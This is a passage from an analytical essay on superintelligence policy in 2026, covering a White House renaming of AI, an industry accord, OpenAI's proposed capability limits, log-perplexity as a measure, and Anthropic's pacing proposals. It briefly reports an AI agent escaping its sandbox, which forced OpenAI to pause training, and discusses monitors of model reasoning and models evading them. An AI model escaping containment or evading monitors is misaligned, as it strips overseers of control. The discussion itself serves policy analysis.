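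It was also hard for outsiders to hold the companies to the accord. Trump posted the page with the signatures on Truth Social, but Inside the Suits had found no text of the accord on the White House website by the evening of 5 October. A promise to test models before release, for example, is much easier to check if the public knows which tests the company agreed to and who sees the results.

The administration presented its voluntary approach as a choice. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). By contrast, Sanders and Casar had proposed their ban on superintelligence that same month. In November, some developers also called for binding rules.

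The signatures are weak evidence of what the companies were trying to build, because the government now used "Super Intelligence" for all AI. A year earlier, the same six signatures on a document about superintelligence would have been remarkable. Only two of the six companies, OpenAI and Meta, were among the five that had adopted superintelligence as a goal by the end of 2025. Amodei, who had preferred the phrase "powerful AI", could sign the accord without changing his views.

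### The "Super Intelligence Force" and the testing centre

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), which also reported that he was likely to name Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as his AI "czar". According to Inside the Suits, Trump announced that four officials would lead the force: the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staff.

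Those offices suggest an interest in security, business conduct and the government's own workforce. None of them is specific to superintelligence, which makes the force a body for AI policy in general. By the following evening, the White House had not posted an order or memorandum setting out the force's powers, so its authority was as unclear as the accord's.

The list does not include the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre. The centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The 2026 order made the "AI" in that name inconsistent with official usage. According to Wiley Rein, NIST announced that it was working to add "super intelligence" to its communications.

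Renaming the centre would not change which models it tests or how well. Kratsios had told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States was working on testing and evaluating models, while arguing against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. But the new term could make the centre's results harder to understand. Whether a model is approaching superintelligence is one of the most useful things a testing centre could tell the public. Under the order, its staff might have to report that a "Super Intelligence" system is not superintelligent, which would be accurate but would confuse almost every reader.

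### How the name spread

Agencies were slow to switch. On 2 October, when the order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits found that by 29 October the site had become "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". The White House menu had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link to "AI.Gov" remained.

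Two days earlier, Trump had complained that The Wall Street Journal still used the old name and promised that "we will be officially BANNING the term". It is unclear what this added, since the order had already directed agencies to stop using the term and he has no power to make a newspaper do so. Some business leaders adopted the new name. Musk wrote about "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", short for "formerly known as", and Michael Dell, whose company sells servers, advertised "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after the order.

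By December, Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy", but some federal agencies were still writing "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump's order also doesn't change the wording of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed exactly a year earlier. A developer in San Francisco may therefore have to use both terms for the same model. Dickey regards this as the main practical problem for companies, since the two terms may refer to the same systems in some documents but not in others.

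### What the renaming did to the word

Amber Sinha, who writes about technology policy, argued that metaphors like this one distort regulation. The hospital sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised makes predictions from data, so it fits the statutory definition and would be called "Super Intelligence" in a federal report. An official who reads that label might trust the tool too much or worry about losing control of it, when the real danger is that it misses patients with sepsis.

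The old name had the same fault to a lesser degree, since calling the tool "intelligence" of any kind is generous. Regulators are supposed to apply the law's definition, whatever its heading, so the distortion is likely to be worse in speeches, purchasing decisions and public debate than in court.

Jason Blazakis, a security scholar, objected that the new name implies a position on where AI is heading. He seems right about the message it sends. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether AI will greatly surpass people, and a government that calls all AI "super" sounds as if it has settled that question. The order's definition doesn't depend on the answer, because it would still apply if AI never improved again. Trump has encouraged the stronger reading of the name. Giella reported that on 4 December Trump called it "a much more accurate term" and added that the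 technology might sometimes be "too super", so a little care was needed.

The ambiguity matters most when people talk about policy. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said that President Xi of China was "all in to SI, as I call it". If he meant superintelligence, the remark supports the argument that China would build it first if America stopped. If he meant AI, as the order's definition implies, he was only making the uncontroversial point that China is investing heavily in AI. Two days earlier he had said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", which could mean that he supports AI or that he wants the technology the October 2025 statement would prohibit.

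"Super Intelligence" differs from "superintelligence" only in its capital letters and space, and the two sound the same in speech. Journalists were already treating them as the same term. Giella describes the order as replacing AI with "SI or superintelligence", in one word, and the summary above Dickey's article uses the same spelling. The White House has also applied the new name retroactively. Its fact sheet refers to the previous administration's "SI policies", which future readers might take to mean that Biden had a policy on superintelligence.

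The renaming does not make the original concept incoherent. "Billion" used to mean a million million in Britain and a thousand million in America, and readers could confuse the two, but both numbers were clear. Anyone who writes about superintelligence after September 2026 has to say which meaning they intend. The order also does not rebut the relevance claim, because renaming existing software, such as spam filters, is not the same as starting to build a superintelligence.

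## November 2026: developers propose limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Altman had called superintelligence OpenAI's main purpose the year before. The paper uses the word in roughly Bostrom's sense rather than the US government's, which would also cover narrow tools, such as spam filters, that need no such limit. A few hours before it was published, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a plan to slow AI development by federal law. Both companies intend to keep building more capable AI, so neither proposal is the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's statement had demanded in October 2025.

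### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

Altman and Brockman justify the first principle by arguing that even perfectly aligned AI might be dangerous, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A minister would face a similar problem with a completely loyal adviser whose plans nobody in the government could follow. The minister could still approve or reject the plans, but couldn't tell a good one from a mistake, and would probably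 end up approving all of them. By the new essay's reasoning, Altman's June 2025 proposal to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available would not be enough.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. This is closer to a promise to stop than anything in "The Gentle Singularity", but it depends on somebody at OpenAI recognising that control is at risk. In the same essay as the commitment, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

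The developers suggest that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of trouble. This helps only while the written reasoning matches what the model is doing and a reader can follow it.

Constantin points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen to those that didn't. A specific limit would not be hard to draft. For example, a rule might require monitors to catch 99 out of 100 deliberately misaligned models, like those in OpenAI's Superalignment plan, before a company trains a stronger model. That number might be wrong, but outsiders could debate it.

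It is more surprising that the 2026 essay names no enforcer, because OpenAI had asked for international inspectors in 2023. The essay discusses the possibility of never building superintelligence more openly than OpenAI did then, but it is less specific about who would stop it from being built.

Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, because every existing model complies with a limit that has no number. Still, the essay contains the beginning of a real limit, because a company could fail a test of whether people can monitor its models.

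### The calls and pauses before the essay

In July 2026, before their chief executives called for action, 1,134 staff at AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did so in an open letter. Constantin counts the letter among the essay's precursors. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Kratsios, speaking to the same council, opposed new international bodies, though someone would have to write and check such standards.

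OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to restrict what it could reach. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

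Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused "at a real competitive cost". The pause lasted only eleven days, but it shows that the company will stop work without waiting for its rivals. It is less reassuring as a model for superintelligence, because OpenAI stopped after its containment had failed. Demonstrating safeguards before each threshold is meant to prevent such a failure.

In October, Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, according to the headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the processors that AI runs on, which makes an agreement between laboratories look attractive by comparison. By early November, Altman was saying in public that human control must constrain superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control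 Of The Future'*. OpenAI's essay has nearly the same title.

### How log-perplexity works

A week before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a measure that such limits could use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly ways to harness one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If this is right, the quality of those predictions should be a good guide to how capable AI is becoming. OpenAI's essay calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

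Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give a model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. Do the same for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

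$N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to token $t_i$, given the tokens before it. $L$ is the model's log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

The score is easier to understand as a probability, $e^{-L}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Low probabilities pull this mean down sharply. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 the first time and 0.18 the second, the ordinary average is 0.54, but the log-perplexity is 0.91, which corresponds to a geometric mean of only 0.40.

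GPT-4's score was also about 0.91, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's post, and the table adds the typical probabilities.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5 |
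| About 0.91 | 0.40 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 0.47 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he expects |

Raising the typical probability of each correct token from 0.40 to 0.47 is a small gain, but it multiplies over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a typical model with a loss of 0.76 gives the exact correct passage about $e^{15}$, or 3.3 million, times as much probability as one with a loss of 0.91.

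The measure has advantages for limiting AI. It needs no human grader, because the next token in the text is the answer, so it partly avoids the evaluation problem that DeepMind's researchers had listed as an obstacle. It also captures gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument and added that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from such efficiency gains.

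However, OpenAI's first principle is about how AI compares with people, and log-perplexity only compares models with each other. Programmers aren't judged by how well they predict the next piece of someone else's code. A limit of 0.70 would therefore need a separate argument about how much more capable than people a model with that score would be.

### The acceleration in 2026

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. These rates come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR based on OpenAI's figures for 13 models.

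At the old rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years, but at the new rate it would take less than one. A model at 0.76 would then be about five or six months from Pachocki's next window, instead of roughly three years at the old rate. The speedup is surprising because under standard scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and training data, progress should slow as the error falls. Pachocki thinks that in 2027 pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could conceivably see an avalanche of fundamental advances like the one in mathematics.

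The exact rate is somewhat uncertain because the steep part of the trend covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text.

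Another possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. Suppose the negative logarithms for a 1,000-token text add up to 910, which gives a score of 0.91. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 800 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the score rises to 1.14 although the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

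Such an error could hide some of the progress made before 2026, but a tokenizer change in 2024 wouldn't explain why scores started to fall quickly two years later. METR also found that Anthropic's models had begun improving faster on benchmarks. That finding covers a different company and uses a different measure, so the acceleration is probably real even if "seven times" is too high.

### What a limit on perplexity would miss

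Log-perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and they connect it to tools. Pachocki writes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, does not reduce the model's perplexity. A company could therefore make a model much more useful without changing its log-perplexity.

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores on this measure, although they came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to allow nothing much better than GPT-4 on this measure, the agreement would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

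Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this gap using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The limit might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

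Halving the speed of progress would still matter a lot to people who want more time for safety research. But while companies now want a low score on the test, under a limit they might prefer one just high enough to be legal. A developer could leave some kinds of code out of the training data so that the model does worse on OpenAI's files but loses little mathematical ability. Inspectors would need a varied set of secret texts and would have to change it regularly.

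Choosing the threshold may be harder than measuring the score. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki can report what happened at 0.76, but for 0.68 to 0.70 he says only that he expects something transformative. Developers could use the score to decide when to stop and run tests, but they would still need the tests to find out whether a model can evade its monitors or help somebody build a weapon.

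Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish their scores. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic and Google to do so, even if the scores can't yet be compared between companies. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing shows competitors how far OpenAI has got. His decision to publish anyway is better evidence that OpenAI wants shared limits than anything in the essay.

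### Amodei's speed limit

In September, two months before OpenAI's essay, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and that progress would "still seem fast". He proposed three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

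Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He also noted that Anthropic wanted to slow a race it was winning. A leading company has less to lose from a limit on the pace of development than one trying to catch up, so its support for a limit is weaker evidence of its motives.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers Karpf by asking for legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. Government agencies or organisations they license would carry out mandatory tests. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a proposal for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach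 certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

This adds an enforcer and a consequence, both missing from OpenAI's essay. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. An AI company that only wanted lighter regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. But Anthropic hasn't supplied the number that OpenAI's essay also lacks. It prefers tests of specific capabilities to perplexity, and Mowshowitz complained that it had failed to name a concrete metric.

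The most original part of the plan is that a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The delay would slow every cycle of self-improvement. With a 60-day wait, no more than about six cycles could fit into a year, which would rule out an intelligence explosion within hours or weeks.

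A waiting period would help much less if the explosion takes a few years. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". The estimate depends on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but the reasoning is convincing, because a company that often trains new AI models will always have a fairly recent one whose waiting period has ended.

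Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised that to 85 and repeated that the driver needs to stop. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, which is little time to discover a problem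 and work out a response.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

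The perplexity figures give this claim some support. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's models improve by about 0.018 in six weeks, which would have taken nearly ten months at the earlier rate. If Anthropic is moving at a similar speed, it has given up meaningful progress. The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, so the company now also has public shareholders who may not want to wait.

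### Limits and prohibitions

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants it to continue unless somebody shows that superintelligence can't be safe. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that companies can do so safely. Häggström and many signatories of the 2025 statement want development to stop until somebody has shown that superintelligence can be safe.

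OpenAI's position is harder to distinguish from the statement, because both would require developers to show adequate safety before proceeding. Until they do, the statement would prohibit all development of superintelligence, whereas OpenAI would let it continue up to the next threshold. OpenAI writes in its essay that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't explain how society would make that decision.

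A strict limit could have the same effect as a ban. If Congress gave an agency the power to block training above a certain threshold and no company could pass its safety tests, development beyond that threshold would stop. The same law would not stop any development if the agency accepted whatever evidence companies offered. The law's effect would depend more on the level of the threshold and the regulators' independence than on whether it was called a limit or a ban.

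In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman's concern: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." OpenAI answers that cautious laboratories would fall behind without shared rules. That is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't excuse a company from acting alone until there is one. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay show that both companies can act alone.

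Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it proves that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this usually works well, but that a company has to build frontier models to have such influence, and that building them encourages its rivals to build them faster too.

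The companies could start with the White House accord, in which they agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could further that aim. But the accord is voluntary, and an agreement between competitors about how good their products may become might also violate competition law. Legislation could solve both problems within the United States. Neither a US law nor an agreement between American companies would bind a developer in China, which is why Amodei combines his proposals with export controls and why the treaty designed at MIRI would start with the United States and China.

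## Does an industry goal answer the charge of speculation?

People who expect superintelligence see the companies' plans to build it as proof that the subject is serious. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, treats the investment as a reason for doubt, and calls the belief that superintelligence threatens humanity "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble".

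The argument that the industry's goal answers the critics has three premises:

1. Leading developers say they aim to build superintelligence.
2. They commit large resources to that aim.
3. If people seriously pursue something with large resources, it is not idle speculation.

It seems to follow that superintelligence is not idle speculation.

Statements from OpenAI, Meta, SSI and Alibaba had made the first premise true by the end of 2025. The second is true with a reservation, since most of the money pays for data centres that also run chatbots or rank adverts. The third is the problem, because "idle speculation" combines two complaints: that nothing depends on the question, and that nobody has good evidence about it. An investor who buys a gold mine that no geologist has surveyed is speculating, even though their money depends on whether there is gold. Serious pursuit of superintelligence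 likewise shows that something depends on the question but doesn't supply the evidence, so it may answer only some of the four claims in the speculation charge.

### Relevance

The relevance claim is the easiest to test because it is partly about what companies are doing. When Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, no large company had publicly named superintelligence as its goal, but several now have.

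That answers the critics only if the companies mean the same thing by superintelligence as the critics did. Microsoft mostly does not, since it wants specialised systems under tight control. Zuckerberg's definition, AI that surpasses people in every way, clearly fits, and so does OpenAI's. According to Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, an OpenAI policy report described superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest people even when those people have AI to help them. This definition is more demanding than Bostrom's, and it adopts the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, between AI and people who use AI. Both the definition and the comparison work only if the AI that helps people is weaker than the AI being judged.

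A company can name superintelligence as its goal without working towards it, but there is also evidence about what companies work on. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but says the company has not made this a priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. He wrote this in September 2026, in a year when mathematical proofs brought AI companies some of their best publicity.

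That same month Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. His reply is useful because in 2024 he had avoided the word "superintelligence" and written about "powerful AI" instead.

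The most convincing evidence that the companies are sincere about this goal may come from a critic who has no reason to flatter them. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks they cannot build superintelligence and have no idea how to. But he also says, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that talking to people connected with OpenAI and Anthropic has increasingly persuaded him that their commitment to futurist ideas is real and drives much of their riskier behaviour.

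So it is false that nobody is trying to build superintelligence. The other half of the relevance claim, that discussing it has no practical bearing, is only partly false. If an inventor rents a workshop to build a perpetual-motion machine, the neighbours have good reason to ask about fire and noise, but not to plan how to share the free energy. Similarly, the companies' pursuit of superintelligence makes it sensible to discuss how they train and test their models. Whether it is sensible to plan for a world with superintelligence depends on whether anyone can build it.

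### Feasibility

For centuries alchemists tried to turn lead into gold, some with the support of princes. The goal was possible, and physicists can now make gold from other elements in particle accelerators, though it costs far more than the gold is worth. But they do it by changing the nucleus of the atom, which the alchemists' furnaces and acids could never do. An observer could not have learned from how hard the alchemists tried that the goal was possible or that their methods would fail.

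Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer comparison, because its purpose was to build intelligent machines. Japan's government announced the project in October 1981, with about $450 million of seed money. Creative Computing (1984) said that "those machines are going to be intelligent." Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described the aim as a computer that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. The designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. One analyst recalled that the designers had initially promised 1,000 processors working in parallel.

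In 1989, seven years into Japan's Fifth Generation project, its team showed American scientists a machine about the size of two refrigerators. It had 16 processors and didn't talk. A version with 64 processors was too heavy to bring. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the project, said that its main goal was now parallel processing and related programming rather than language comprehension, and that by that measure progress was very satisfactory. Three years later the project was ending without meeting many of its goals, and the government offered the software to anyone who wanted it, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Fuchi told the newspaper that people had once criticised the project as too reckless and now criticised it for failing to achieve such grand goals.

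Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The government therefore spent roughly what it had promised, and trained people worked on the problem for ten years, so the effort was sincere. The chosen method seemed sensible in 1982, but the computer industry then went in a different direction.

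Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 would cover that sum in little more than a day, ignoring inflation. A bigger budget pays for more attempts, but a company can still choose the wrong method, and Newport thinks the AI companies have done so. He writes that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough and that many key innovations are missing.

The Japanese announcement also frightened competitors. American companies set up a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the US Defense Department, partly in response, began a long programme whose plans included self-navigating tanks. An observer in the mid-1980s could have concluded from these three large efforts that intelligent machines must be close, although two of them were reactions to the first.

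Atomic power is the opposite case, because almost nobody was pursuing it and leading experts dismissed it. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told an audience in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power by transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to a report in The Times quoted by Today in Science History. Nine years later Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

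Rutherford had good reasons for what he said. Physicists in 1933 were mostly firing protons and other positively charged particles at nuclei, which are also positive and repel them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, only about one shot in a million was a direct hit, and Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context and compares getting power that way to fueling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

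The physicist Leo Szilard took the remark as a challenge and thought of another method. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard didn't know of any such element. His 1934 patent relied mostly on reactions of carbon and beryllium that involved particles nobody had observed, and the device it described would not have worked. A reader in 1935 would have been sensible to ignore it. In late 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, which gave Szilard the element he needed.

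Until then, his determination gave other people very little evidence about whether atomic power was possible, while the discovery of fission gave them a great deal. Three famous cases can't show how often grand projects succeed, because people remember them for being extreme. But in all three, an observer would have learned more from how well the methods worked than from who was pursuing the goal. By that standard, today's developers are doing much better than Fuchi was. His machine could not talk after seven years of work, whereas today's AI agents have made rapid progress on the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

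A reader who replied to Newport's essay argued that no method could work. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose inferred that, for any given machine, people can see the truth of a statement it can never prove. The reader concluded that even the cleverest machine will sometimes need human help. But a person can be sure that the statement is true only by knowing that the axioms are consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a large AI model. The argument also applies only to machines that never make mistakes. A superintelligence has to beat people at nearly all tasks, and it could do that while making errors and failing at one contrived puzzle. The argument fails for these logical reasons,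 and if it were sound, no amount of investment could refute it.

### How much an announcement should change an estimate

A calculation shows how weak the evidence from an announcement is. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is near, say within ten years. Suppose also that a company would announce it as a goal with probability 0.9 if it were near and 0.6 if it were not. The second probability is high because the announcement is useful either way. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, by a venture capital firm, suggests that the label helped Meta justify its capital spending and recruit researchers, who would rather work on superintelligence than on adverts. After the announcement, the chance that superintelligence is near becomes

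$$\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.6\times 0.8}=\frac{0.18}{0.66}\approx 0.27$$

One company's announcement raises the estimate from 20% to about 27%. Five such announcements would raise it to about 65% if each company had decided independently. But AI companies watch one another as closely as governments watched Japan in the 1980s, and if four of the five were only following the first, the estimate should stay at 27%. The right figure is probably closer to 27% than to 65%, because Meta hired much of its new laboratory from OpenAI, and Microsoft's announcement followed a change in its contract with OpenAI.

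A company's decision not to announce the goal would have been more informative. With the same probabilities, it would cut the estimate from 20% to about 6%. The relevance claim therefore once gave some support to the feasibility claim, because if superintelligence were close, somebody would presumably be trying to build it. Critics can no longer use that argument, but this strengthens the other side's case only slightly.

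An observation is strong evidence that superintelligence is near when it would be much more likely if that were true than if it were false, even if it would be unlikely in both cases.

| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Probability if superintelligence is near | Probability if it is not | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces the goal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| A company gives up revenue to pursue it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |
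| AI starts to speed up AI research measurably | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |

SSI gives up revenue by selling nothing. A costly commitment like this is good evidence that a company believes what it says, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Japan's commitment was costly too. Technical results can be evidence of both the company's sincerity and the truth of its belief, if outsiders can check them.

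Pachocki has supplied evidence of both kinds. In September he wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that the pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but readers could not check those results. In November he published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, from which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated the sevenfold acceleration. Those figures should change a sceptic's estimate much more than the September essay did. It is hard to say how much more, because nobody knows how likely AI research would be to speed up like this if superintelligence were still decades away. If that probability is 0.15 rather than 0.05, the estimate in the last row is only 33%.

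### Coherence

People can spend a lot of money on a goal without making it clear. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed a book about the Fifth Generation project. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) calls the project's central idea, "knowledge information processing", vague. That vagueness made it easier for Fuchi to report satisfactory progress with a machine that couldn't talk. A company that never says what would count as superintelligence could also report satisfactory progress more easily.

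*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) makes the newest case for the coherence claim. It draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be ordered and added. Length qualifies, because two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as one two-metre plank. IQ doesn't qualify, because it records how far a person is from a group's average and has no true zero, so a score of 140 isn't twice as much intelligence as 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

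This is a good objection to Altman's claim in "Three Observations" that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, because Altman doesn't give a unit for intelligence. It is a weaker objection to superintelligence. "Better than the best people" requires only a ranking on each task, just as diamond can be ranked the hardest mineral on the Mohs scale even though the scale's steps are uneven. "Greatly better" requires more than a ranking, but many tasks have their own units, such as the time the work takes or the number of experts who would have to cooperate to match it. DeepMind's researchers used both in their definition.

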